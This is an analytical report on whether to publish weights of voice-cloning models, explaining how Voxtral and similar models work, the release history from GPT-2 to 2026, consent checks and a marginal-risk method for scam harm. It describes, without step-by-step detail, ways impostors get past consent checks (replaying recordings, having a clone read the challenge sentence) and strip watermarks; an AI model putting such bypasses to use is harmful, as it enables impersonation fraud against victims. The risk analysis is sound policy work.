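# Releasing the weights of expressive speech and voice-cloning models: added misuse, benefits and safeguards

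## What a voice-cloning model is and what its weights contain

Text-to-speech software turns text into spoken audio. Screen readers and telephone menus have used it for decades, usually with a few built-in voices. A voice-cloning model is a text-to-speech model that can also speak in a particular person's voice, given a recording of it. The model consists mainly of its weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

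Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Open weights are trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, whatever the licence says. Whether developers should publish the weights of voice-cloning models is contested, because the same file can give a voice back to someone who has lost theirs and can help a criminal pose as a relative on the phone.

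Older synthetic voices mostly read aloud in one even tone. Expressive speech adds emotion, changes of pace, hesitation and laughter. *VibeVoice* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model for generating podcasts that reproduces turn-taking, breaths and lip smacks. The French company Mistral treats such habits as part of the voice, and its *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) lists pauses, rhythm, intonation and disfluencies (the "ums" and false starts of ordinary talk) among the things its model picks up from a speaker. These cues are easy to lose, and Peng and colleagues skipped the usual noise cleaning of their training recordings because they had noticed that it damaged interjections and the melody of emotional speech.

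Zero-shot voice cloning means copying a voice absent from the training data, using a short recording (the reference clip) and no further training. The ability comes from how developers set up the training. In *Voxtral TTS*, Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2026) built each training example from a reference recording, the transcript of a second recording, and the second recording itself, and scored the model only on how well it predicted the second recording. Over many examples, the model learns the general skill of speaking a given text in a given voice. The weights therefore need not contain anything about the person whose voice a user later copies, because the clip supplies the voice. Removing someone's recordings from the training data would not prevent others from cloning their voice.

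### From reference clip to waveform

Voxtral TTS, which Mistral released in March 2026, accepts clips of 3 to 30 seconds. A user could give it ten seconds of someone talking and a sentence for that voice to speak.

The clip first enters the encoder of the model's codec, which has one network to compress audio and another to restore it. A speech model's voice encoder is the component that turns a reference clip into the numbers on which the model conditions its output, and here the codec's encoder does that job. Ten seconds of audio at 24,000 samples a second is 240,000 numbers. The encoder cuts these into 1,000 patches of 240 samples and then halves the rate three times, which leaves 125 frames, or 12.5 per second. It describes each frame with 292 numbers. It replaces a block of 256 of them with one entry from a learned list of 8,192, and rounds each of the other 36 to one of 21 levels. Each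 frame is then represented by 37 whole numbers, called tokens.

The first token is "semantic". Liu and colleagues trained it to line up with the internal states of Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, so it mostly carries what the speaker says. The other 36 are "acoustic" and carry the detail of how it sounds. The amount of data per second is

12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 2,140 bits, or 2.14 kilobits, per second.

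Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits (yes-or-no choices). Picking one of 8,192 semantic entries takes 13 bits. Picking one of 21 levels takes about 4.39 bits, and 36 such picks take about 158. Each frame therefore takes about 171 bits, and there are 12.5 frames a second. Uncompressed audio at the common 16 bits a sample would take 384,000 bits a second, roughly 180 times as much. The ten-second clip takes up less than 3 kilobytes, about as much as a page of typed text, and more than nine tenths of that encodes the sound rather than the words.

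The next component is the backbone, a language model with 3.4 billion parameters that Mistral adapted from its text model Ministral 3B. It receives the clip's frames followed by the text of the new sentence. It then predicts one semantic token for each new frame in turn, using both this input and its own earlier output, until it produces an end-of-audio marker.

A semantic token alone is not yet sound. For every frame a smaller network of 390 million parameters fills in the 36 acoustic values by a method called flow matching. It starts from 36 random numbers, x, and moves them towards plausible values in eight steps:

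x(t + 1/8) = x(t) + v/8, where v = 1.2 × v(with h) − 0.2 × v(without h).

Here h is the backbone's internal state for that frame, which reflects both the text and the reference clip, and v is the direction of movement that the network predicts. The network predicts v twice, with h and without it, and the formula moves the result slightly past the prediction made with h, away from the one made without it. The factor of 1.2 is a compromise, because larger values improved nearly all the automatic scores, but listeners at Mistral found that the speech then followed the clip too closely and missed emotions implied by the text. The model rounds each of the 36 results to one of 21 levels and passes them back to the backbone for the next frame.

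Finally, the codec's decoder, which mirrors the encoder, turns the tokens into a waveform. It can begin before the sentence is complete. With a ten-second clip and 500 characters of text, Liu and colleagues measured a delay of 70 milliseconds before the first audio on one data-centre graphics chip, which is short enough for live conversation.

Voxtral does not accept written instructions about emotion. The reference clip sets the speaker's manner as well as their identity, so to make the model sound angry, the testers gave it a different clip in which the same speaker sounded angry. Without such a clip, the model infers a mood from the wording, as with "This is the best day of my life!" A user who has only a calm recording of someone therefore depends on the text to convey fear or joy.

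Other models divide the work differently. VibeVoice uses 7.5 frames a second and represents them as continuous values instead of tokens from a fixed list, which helps it produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. The sample code for Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini*, an openly released model with 0.9 billion parameters, first condenses a clip of 5 to 10 seconds into a "speaker embedding", a numerical description of the voice, then generates output and decodes it into sound. All three models have a component that reads the clip, one that generates output, and one that turns that output into sound.

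### Scoring how close the copy is

Developers usually report speaker similarity, a score for how close generated speech is to the reference voice. A separate speaker-recognition model turns each recording into a vector, a list of numbers, so that recordings of the same person have similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two recordings' vectors a and b, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

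Liu and colleagues used ECAPA-TDNN, a recognition model built for speaker verification (software that checks whether a caller's voice matches an enrolled customer). On one multilingual test, Voxtral's clones scored from 0.587 in French to 0.839 in Hindi, with English at 0.786. A better benchmark for these scores than the maximum of 1 is the 0.843 that real recordings scored against the originals after the team passed them through the codec and back, without cloning. That test used different recordings, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that compression alone accounts for a good part of the gap between the clones' scores and 1.

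Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. The larger VibeVoice model's score of 0.692, for example, was measured on long podcasts with several speakers. A high score also does not mean that a listener would mistake the copy for the person. Liu and colleagues compared two commercial models from ElevenLabs and found that the one that did better on most automatic measures did worse with human listeners.

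### The parts of a release

Developers release a model as a folder of files. The download page for Mistral's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603* on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists an 8-gigabyte weights file (about four billion parameters at two bytes each), a small settings file, a file for splitting text into tokens, a folder of preset voices and a licence label. The preset voices are already encoded, so they work without the voice encoder. Because the model's components pass only numbers to one another, a developer can publish some and hold back others.

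| Part | In Voxtral's case | What it lets a user do |
|---|---|---|
| Voice encoder | One half of the 300-million-parameter codec; not in the public files | Turn any clip into a voice for the model to copy; turn recordings into training data |
| Backbone and flow-matching network | 3.4 billion and 390 million parameters | Generate new speech; adapt the model by further training |
| Decoder | The other half of the codec | Turn tokens into audible sound |
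| Preset voices | 20 voices in nine languages | Speak in those voices only |
| Inference code | vLLM-Omni, an open-source program | Run the model without writing software for it |
| Training code | Not in the public files | Fine-tune without having to reconstruct the method |
| Licence | CC BY-NC 4.0, non-commercial use | Know which uses the developer permits |

The first row matters most for cloning. Mistral withheld the encoder, so the open version offers only fixed voices, as Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reported. Customers copy other voices through Mistral's own platform. The licence, in the last row, differs from the other items because it creates legal obligations but doesn't stop the files from running for someone who ignores it.

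The weights would also be the hardest part for outsiders to replace. Peng and colleagues trained the smaller version of VibeVoice on 64 data-centre chips for about 170 hours, or nearly 11,000 chip-hours, using an internal collection of podcasts. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids both the training and the data collection.

A voice can also be cloned by fine-tuning, which is further training of a released model on new data, such as recordings of one speaker. Unlike using a reference clip, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the speaker's voice becomes part of the file. It takes more audio and skill than cloning from a few seconds of speech, but it can follow the speaker's habits more closely. The Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026) offers both methods, labelled "instant" and "fine-tuned" cloning. As an indication of how much audio a closer copy requires, *Voxtral 3*, Mistral's October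 2026 announcement of Voxtral's successor, advertises a "Pro Voice" option for professional users that works from 30 minutes of recordings. Missing training code is little more than an inconvenience for fine-tuning, as shown by the four fine-tuned versions that came to be listed on Voxtral's Hugging Face page.

### Open weights and hosted access

With a hosted service, the model stays on the developer's servers. The user opens an account, sends text and perhaps a voice clip, and gets audio back. Mistral charged $0.016 per thousand characters for hosted access to Voxtral. Because every request goes through its servers, the developer can log who asked for what, refuse a suspicious clip, close an account, hand records to the police, or quickly change the model for all users.

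Once somebody runs a downloaded copy, the developer has none of these powers. The developer has no account to ban, and usage logs exist only if the user keeps them. Some users have legitimate reasons to want this. Mistral markets Voxtral 3 to organisations partly on the promise that they can run it on their own infrastructure and decide whether to keep any audio, which a hospital or bank may well require.

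A developer also cannot recall the weights. Mistral's documentation page *Voxtral TTS* marks the March model as deprecated since 31 October 2026 and points new customers to its successor, but still offers the weights. Deleting them there would not remove existing copies. *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, Mistral's model card accompanying the files, recorded 86,736 downloads in one month and twelve "quantised" versions, which store the weights less precisely to save space. One repository of converted files, *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, legitimately redistributes the model under Mistral's licence.

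Those conversions are also a mild example of how users can freely modify a released model. In *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF*, the independent developer TrevorJS reduced the model from about 8 gigabytes to 2.67 and ran it in a web browser on the visitor's own machine. Users can also remove a safety feature such as a watermark (an inaudible signal that a matching detector can find) if a separate piece of the inference code adds it.

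A developer that releases the weights of one model may withhold those of the next. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, noted that Voxtral 3, unlike every earlier Voxtral, came with no public download. The hosted version offers zero-shot cloning, according to Mistral's *Changelog*. Anyone who wants to run the model on their own machines has to arrange it with Mistral, so the company at least knows who is running it.

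### The hardware a user needs

According to Mistral's model card, the March model needs one graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. That may be too little, since vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a setup guide for the recommended software, lists 24 gigabytes and reports a peak of about 20.5 on an RTX 4090, a card sold for gaming. Either way, a well-equipped home computer is enough. The shrunken version needs less memory but is slower. On a small NVIDIA desktop machine, it took 1.6 seconds of computing to produce each second of speech. TrevorJS reached real time by cutting the flow-matching steps from eight to three, and a speech recogniser still transcribed the one test sentence perfectly. On larger hardware, Liu and colleagues served 32 simultaneous users from a single data-centre chip, each with a delay of about half a second.

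Some open models are much larger. The full version of Fish Audio's Drama 3, from October 2026, needs 37 gigabytes of graphics memory by Bartlett's account, more than any ordinary home graphics card has. Others can run without a graphics card. Bartlett lists Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, a voice-cloning model from Alibaba's Qwen team with 2.5 gigabytes of weights, and an unofficial conversion of it that runs on an ordinary processor using about 1.9 gigabytes.

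Pocket TTS, which the research lab Kyutai released in January 2026, is smaller still, with 100 million parameters, a fortieth of Voxtral's size. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page states that a user who runs it locally can clone a voice from any audio sample. Kyutai's documentation, *Pocket TTS*, gives its speed as about six times real time on two processor cores of a MacBook Air. According to eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS*, the model needs only five seconds of audio, and the copy reproduces the speaker's accent and emotion as well as the acoustics of the room.

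Small models tend to produce lower-quality speech. Gölge (2026), in *Machine Learns*, tested twelve of them on an ordinary processor in November and wrote that many sounded worse than expected. But people can already clone a voice on a thin laptop without an account on any service, and the choice between a laptop and a gaming graphics card now depends mostly on how good the copy has to be.

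## How developers moved from withholding voice models to releasing them

### GPT-2 and staged release

The debate about withholding generative models began with text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent prose for its time, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce spam and fake news. It adopted what it called staged release, which means widening access in steps, by releasing larger models or admitting more users, while watching for misuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

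Between steps, OpenAI looked for signs of abuse and gave some outside researchers early access to the larger versions. A team at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of the generated text. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

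That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies. The last stage of the delay had also lost much of its purpose, because in August two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replica of the full-size model, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, later set out the wider range of choices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Her scale has six levels:

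1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model.
2. Gradual or staged: access widens over time.
3. Hosted: people use the model through the developer's own website.
4. Cloud or API access: other companies' software can send requests to it.
5. Downloadable: anyone can fetch the weights.
6. Fully open: the training data and code are available too.

At more open levels of release, outsiders can inspect and adapt more of the system, and the developer has less control over what they do with it. A speech model can be released at two levels at once, since a company may let everyone use its preset voices while keeping voice cloning to itself.

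### The withheld models of 2023

In January 2023 a Microsoft team showed that the methods behind text models also worked for voices. Wang, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) described VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. They trained it on 60,000 hours of speech, and it could copy a voice from a three-second recording, keeping the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room. The team thought more data and a bigger model could almost solve zero-shot cloning, and warned that people might use VALL-E to fool voice identification or impersonate someone.

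Microsoft published the paper without any code. At first, reporters only guessed that the warning and the decision were connected, as in AI Business' *Microsoft's VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio*. Microsoft was clearer about the successor, calling VALL-E 2 purely a research project on its project page and saying it had no plans to put it in a product or widen public access. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reported speech on a par with human recordings, and said real-world use should come with a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a model to detect the output.

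In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample and repair or replace words in the middle of a recording. Meta published a paper and audio samples but withheld the model and code, citing the risk of misuse. It also described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

Both companies withheld the weights but published papers explaining the method, and a competent programmer could work from those. Before the end of the year, Feiteng Li had published an unofficial implementation of VALL-E. Code like this must be trained before it can clone a voice, but it saves the next team a good deal of work. The startup Coqui went further in 2023 and released the weights of its own cloning model, XTTS v2, on Hugging Face.

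### Voice Engine and VoiceCraft

OpenAI had a voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, by late 2022. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company began showing it to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. In September it used the model to give ChatGPT a voice, and in November it offered software developers six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. Millions of people could hear Voice Engine before OpenAI let any outsider clone a voice with it.

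OpenAI disclosed the cloning ability on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The company said it would preview the technology but not release it widely for now, and pointed to the risks in an election year. Only a small group of partners had access. They had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the output and monitored how partners used it. Before any broad release, it wanted a check that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices, and a "no-go" list to block imitations of prominent people.

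OpenAI had originally planned to go somewhat further. All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*, which reproduces reporting by TechCrunch, described a draft announcement, dated 7 March 2024, of a plan to give about 100 trusted developers access.

A group at the University of Texas at Austin and the company Rembrand developed VoiceCraft. Its GitHub page, *VoiceCraft*, shows that the weights went up on 28 March, the day before OpenAI announced Voice Engine, so it was not a response to Voice Engine, although people soon treated the two as rivals. The group also published training code and instructions for fine-tuning. Running VoiceCraft took some technical skill at first, but within two weeks volunteers had built a version that worked in a web browser. The licence on the weights forbade commercial use, and a disclaimer prohibited cloning anyone without consent.

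VoiceCraft's quality was high for the time. In *VoiceCraft*, Peng, Huang, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) asked paid listeners to rate 80 generated clips on a five-point scale. For similarity to the speaker, VoiceCraft averaged 4.34, against 4.07 for VALL-E, 3.44 for XTTS v2 and 4.44 for real recordings of the same person. The gap with real speech was wider for naturalness, at 4.17 against 4.48. Microsoft had not released VALL-E, so the version tested was presumably an outside reproduction, and the original may have been better.

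The VoiceCraft group accepted that criminals could use the model for impersonation and fraud, but argued for releasing it anyway. They reasoned that defenders need access to a technology to find its weaknesses and build countermeasures, and that many outside researchers will do this faster than one company. They said they were also working on watermarks and detectors.

Some evidence supports the first half of this. In *CodecFake* (2024), detectors trained on older kinds of synthetic speech did poorly against VALL-E and two related systems. Detectors trained on speech run through neural audio codecs, the compression step in such models, did far better. The best had an equal error rate of 0.4% on VALL-E, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it missed 0.4% of fakes and flagged 0.4% of real clips. Defenders clearly benefit from the right training material, but here the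 codecs were enough to produce it, and the researchers used demo samples to test the detectors on the two related systems. A developer could withhold the cloning model and instead release the codec or give defenders a large set of generated clips. The VoiceCraft group did not explain why defenders would need the whole model. One plausible reason is that it would let them produce fakes in any voice and under any conditions.

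### What became of Voice Engine

A year after the preview, Voice Engine was still limited to its test partners. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to cloning in December 2025, under the name Custom Voices, but only for "eligible customers", who have to go through OpenAI's sales team. According to TechCrunch, Custom Voices was also Voice Engine's earlier name.

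That was still the rule in October 2026. To copy a voice, a customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages. The voice in that recording must match the voice in the sample to be copied. The sample can last up to 60 seconds, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. The consent recording is essentially the check that OpenAI said in 2024 should come before a broad release. Any API customer, however, can create a new voice from a written description, which involves no recording of a real person.

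Other companies offer voice cloning with fewer restrictions. xAI lets users make up to 30 custom voices for free in its console, though it reserves access through the API for enterprise customers.

### The permissive releases of 2025 and 2026

VoiceCraft's licence barred commercial use, but later models were released on looser terms. Resemble AI released Chatterbox in 2025 under the MIT licence, with a watermark on by default, according to the reference list of *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026). Zyphra released ZONOS2 under Apache 2.0 in June 2026. Both licences let anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the legal notices, and neither restricts whose voice a user may copy.

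Small research teams now release large models too. In *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, Arata and Kurihara (2026) published the weights of a four-billion-parameter model trained on about 170,000 hours of English, Chinese and Japanese speech, nearly three times as much audio as Microsoft used for VALL-E. Some developers, including Mistral with Voxtral and Kyutai with Kyutai TTS, have published a model but withheld the component that encodes new voices.

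Nearly all of these teams describe the same danger in their papers, and it tells the reader very little about what they went on to do:

| Model | Decision | Reason or condition given |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E 2 (June 2024) | Withheld | Real-world use should include speaker approval and a detector |
| VoiceShop (April 2024) | Withheld | Social responsibility; some of the data is proprietary |
| VoiceCraft (March 2024) | Released | Openness speeds up countermeasures |
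| T5Gemma-TTS (April 2026) | Released | Reproducibility; those who deploy it should consider safeguards |
| AudioCALM (June 2026) | Release planned | Research licence bans cloning without consent |
| Alania-2 (October 2026) | Withheld | None |

*VoiceShop* (2024) describes a system for changing the age, gender or accent of a recorded voice. It cites both commercial limits on sharing data and responsibility as reasons for withholding the system. The two are hard to separate, because a team that already cannot share its data for commercial reasons loses little by also citing responsibility.

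The bigger change is in who is expected to protect against misuse. The VALL-E 2 team treated speaker consent as a requirement for any real-world system. Arata and Kurihara released a working cloner and urged "practitioners" to consider watermarks, consent checks and limits on deployment before using it in products. Companies have a reputational reason to follow that advice, but someone planning a fraud has no reason to.

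In *AudioCALM*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) say they plan to release a model for speech, music and sound effects under a licence that prohibits impersonation and fraud. They acknowledge that licence terms alone won't stop a determined adversary, and they consider outside work on detection and on tracing the origin of audio necessary as well. None of the ethics sections for the released models estimates how much harm the release would add.

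### A current refusal

Developers still withhold some voice models. PatientDesk AI kept the weights of Alania-2, its Turkish system, private. The company published a detailed report, its evaluation code and three datasets, including 3,411 hours of synthetic speech. It also released a tiny model that has a single fixed voice and cannot clone others.

The report gives no reason for withholding the weights. It mentions that they are not public in its ethics section, but in the paragraph about training data. The company sells access to the model through its API, so I would guess its motive was mainly commercial, though ethical concerns would also have been a reason to withhold the weights.

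Hosting lets the company check who is cloning whom, at least for some users. For fine-tuned clones, which copy a voice more closely than instant ones, the voice's owner must read a random sentence aloud in the browser within 15 minutes, and software compares this reading with the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 speakers, the software wrongly accepted 0.45% of mismatched pairs and wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine ones. For instant clones, the user only has to state that the speaker has agreed.

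To stop people from passing the test by having an instant clone read the challenge sentence, the company's API refuses to generate any sentence currently in use as a challenge. But the block only covers the company's own service. An impostor could try the same trick with an open model, so one developer's release can weaken another's safeguard.

Withholding *Alania-2* does rather little to hinder impersonators, because a suitable open model already exists. Alania-2 was trained mostly on audio generated by VoxCPM2, a larger model with public weights that supports 30 languages, including Turkish. When the company trained VoxCPM2 further on its own data, the resulting model was much better than Alania-2 at reproducing a voice from an English recording in Turkish speech, with a speaker similarity of 0.64 compared with 0.41.

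### Is withholding futile?

The simplest argument for release is that withholding a model achieves nothing if someone else will publish an equivalent. The Decoder's *Open-source voice cloning model "Voice Craft" steamrolls over OpenAI's ethical concerns* made this argument in 2024. OpenAI's caution about Voice Engine seemed irrelevant because VoiceCraft was already available. GPT-2 had also once been thought too dangerous to publish, but it was soon far behind models anyone could download.

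The article also argued that OpenAI should not act as gatekeeper for such a technology. This objection is about who should decide, so it would apply even if withholding worked perfectly.

The futility claim can be checked roughly against dates, by asking how long it took for a comparable open model to appear:

| Withheld model | Announced | Comparable open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | Brown students' copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
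| VALL-E | January 2023 | VoiceCraft, March 2024 | Nearly 15 months |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | VoiceCraft, March 2024 | 9 months |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | VoiceCraft, March 2024 | None; over a year from when OpenAI built it |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | F5-TTS, October 2024 | 4 months |
| Alania-2 | October 2026 | VoxCPM2, earlier in 2026 | None; the open model came first |

These delays depend heavily on which models count as comparable. The VALL-E row relies on the VoiceCraft group's own listening test, and the Voicebox row on the two models having similar abilities rather than on a direct comparison. The VALL-E 2 row has the weakest support. Arata and Kurihara describe F5-TTS as competitive in quality, and in their English test it had the highest speaker similarity of the five systems, but a speech recogniser made more errors on its output than there were words in the text. A stricter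 standard would lengthen some of the delays, while counting XTTS v2 as comparable would shorten those in the first two speech rows to less than a year.

Even so, withholding VALL-E and Voicebox caused real delays, so it is wrong to say that withholding voice models was simply futile in 2023. The argument for futility is much stronger for Voice Engine. By the time OpenAI announced it, VoiceCraft was online and several startups were selling voice cloning, as Fortune (2024) reported. Authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice before the state's primary. Withholding Voice Engine could not have prevented those calls, because whoever made them had used something else.

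OpenAI wanted to use the delays to get banks to phase out voice-based authentication, encourage policies protecting people's voices, educate the public, and speed up work on tracing the origin of audio. It did brief policymakers from mid-2023, months before VoiceCraft. But in neither of its two accounts does OpenAI name a bank that dropped voice checks or a policy that changed as a result. The benefit is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. Delay helps only if defenders act in the meantime, and a company that withholds a model has limited power to make them act.

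A better reply to the futility argument is that teams who release a model because "others will anyway" help bring about the releases they expect. Each release gives the next team the same reason to publish, and can also give it material to build on. The VoiceCraft group thanked Li for his reproduction of VALL-E and a team at Meta for an openly released audio codec. Alania-2 is an even clearer case, because its main training set includes 16,423 hours of synthetic speech from VoxCPM2, an open model. One data-centre chip running VoxCPM2 produces 83 seconds of speech per second, so generating that audio took at least 200 chip-hours. Training took about 210 more. PatientDesk AI used synthetic speech because it could not get enough Turkish recordings of the quality it needed. Without an open model, it would have had to find the speech some other way.

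Norms among hosted services matter for a similar reason. OpenAI required the speaker's consent in its 2024 preview and still does in the product it sells now, and PatientDesk AI asks for a live reading from people who want its closest copies. Customers may come to expect such checks. The checks won't deter a fraudster who is willing to install an open model, but plenty of misuse is presumably casual, and casual users tend to use whatever is easiest. But the browser version of VoiceCraft suggests that an open model can become easy to use within weeks of its release, and these norms are less useful once a convenient open alternative exists.

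Withholding also lets a developer change its mind. OpenAI could widen access gradually as it built its consent check, and could still narrow it again. A team that has published weights cannot restrict access again, which is a reason to wait when the risks are unclear, even if the wait turns out to be short.

I think the futility argument is now mostly right for ordinary English cloning from a short clip, because good open models are plentiful and withholding another changes little. The argument is much weaker for a model that can do something the open ones cannot, such as convincingly express distress in a language they handle badly. Its developer would be the first to release that ability, and the delays of 2023 suggest that being first can mean a lead of about a year.

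## How to measure the harm an open release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing tools. Estimating it for a voice model means comparing what happens if the weights are public with what happens if they are not, and nobody can observe both. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) helped spread the idea in the debate over open weights. It sets out a method and applies it to several kinds of misuse, including voice-cloning scams.

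### The six steps

The method comes from threat modelling in computer security. It can be applied, for example, to distress scams, calls in which a criminal poses as a relative in an emergency and asks for money.

1. Threat: who would do what to whom. A gang takes a teenager's voice from an online video and phones his grandmother to say he has been arrested.
2. Existing risk: how much of this happens without open models.
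3. Existing defences: what already stops such calls, from fraud laws to a bank clerk who asks why a customer wants so much cash.
4. Added risk: what open models change, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ease of defence: how far new or better defences could offset that change.
6. Assumptions: what the analysis takes for granted, such as how fast the models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues scored one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. For voice cloning, they scored a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone. It described the threat and its assumptions clearly, but said little about how well existing defences worked and hardly compared open models with closed ones. A study with such gaps may still be correct, but it can't show on its own that open release adds harm.

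The method leads to different conclusions for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for fake intimate images. People could fine-tune an open image model on one person and pass the result to others with no technical skill, who could run it on a phone or laptop. Voice cloning shares most of these features, and zero-shot cloning doesn't need the fine-tuning. But the developers of closed image models could enforce some guardrails, whereas sellers of voice cloning have often had very weak ones.

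Developers have begun to build the method into their own procedures. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out rules for open releases on behalf of Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Under these rules, developers should compare a model with existing tools and proprietary models, and treat the added risk as minimal if the model offers only what is already cheap and easy to get. A model that exceeds the best closed ones needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one far behind needs only light checks.

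Tse and colleagues also ask developers to assess the most dangerous version of a model a skilled user could make from the weights, because a skilled team can strip out the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. They wrote the framework for general-purpose models near the frontier, so it does not formally cover speech models, but the same reasoning easily applies to them.

### A simple formula

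For scams, the existing risk and the added risk can be put into one line:

Added harm = L × s

L is the money victims lose in a year to scams that use a cloned voice. It should include only scams that use the released model, or scams that use any open model if the question is about open release in general. The other term, s, is the share of those losses that would not have happened if the criminals had only the next-best tool. Suppose criminals take $10 million with a certain model and would have taken $9 million without it. Then s is 10% and the added harm is $1 million.

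The added harm depends on both s and how many people use cloned voices for fraud, so even a low s can mean serious harm if many people do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Both terms are hard to estimate. L has to come from fraud records, but an NBC News report carried by NBC Miami noted that there was little research on how often audio scams use AI. For s, an analyst has to guess what the same criminals would otherwise have done. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly calculates the additional expected harm per year from cyberattacks under different release conditions, but all its inputs are illustrative estimates of its own. A figure for voice cloning would have much the same weakness today.

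The formula also leaves out, or makes it easy to miss, several kinds of harm.

One is the effect of cheaper attempts. If one call in a thousand succeeds and brings in $2,000, a call earns $2 on average, and a gang will make calls only if each costs less than that. If the cost falls from $3 to $1, unprofitable calls become profitable, even if the voice sounds no better. The resulting losses belong in s, but an analyst who estimates s by comparing how good the tools sound will miss them. Loss figures also leave out the 999 failed calls, some of them frightening. The price of the software probably matters little here. At Mistral's price for hosted Voxtral, a 500-character script costs less than a cent, so free weights save a criminal almost nothing per call.

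New attackers are harder to account for. Past losses come from people who were already committing fraud, but a release may attract others who would never have uploaded a stolen voice to a company that keeps records. The formula also leaves out harm that involves no money. It would count the harm from the Biden robocalls, which told people not to vote, as zero.

The shorter method also leaves out benefits, as does the longer one. Kapoor and colleagues say the longer method offers no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits, or to measure what is lost by not releasing.

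### What criminals could use instead

The value of s depends on the next-best alternative. The main candidates are commercial cloning services, already released open models, and people who can act.

The best evidence on commercial services is a test that the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published in March 2025. Its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, said that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers worked much as an impostor would. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), they gave the products existing recordings of a Consumer Reports employee. NBC described how each product checked for consent:

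| Product | Consent check | Price of a custom clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box | $5 |
| Speechify | Tick a box | Free |
| PlayHT | Tick a box | Free |
| Lovo | Tick a box | Free |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live; the testers played a recording from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | Record a set consent statement | Free |

So only two products had a technical check, and only Descript's was somewhat effective. An impostor could still get past it by cloning the voice with another service and having the clone read the statement. Thomas Claburn of The Register reported that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account.

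A criminal needs only one careless service. In March 2025, someone without open weights could therefore clone a stranger's voice for free in a web browser, which suggests a low s for any open model of similar quality. However, the test covered what it takes to make a clone, not whether the companies later noticed misuse and closed accounts, and the companies may have tightened their checks since.

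The weaker the checks at hosted services, the less harm an open release appears to add. If every service adopted a consent check like OpenAI's, releasing the same weights would add more harm.

Open models that are already out make a firmer baseline, since nobody can tighten their rules or take them back. They can also match or beat newer models at copying a voice. In *VibeVoice Technical Report*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the smaller VibeVoice on about 1,000 short English samples. It scored 0.689 for speaker similarity, below the 0.714 scored by MaskGCT, an open model from the year before. VibeVoice's advance was in long, expressive conversation, which is more useful to a podcast producer than to a scammer faking a short, panicked call.

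Human impersonators ran distress scams before voice cloning existed. A caller can sob, blame a bad line and let the victim supply the grandchild's name. Experiments on listeners are needed to measure how much a cloned voice adds to this, but the answer surely depends on the target. An actor may fool a frightened grandparent, but would have more trouble posing as a chief executive to an assistant who talks to that executive every day, and would be very unlikely to pass speaker verification. The value of s therefore probably differs a lot between kinds of fraud.

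### Open and closed models compared

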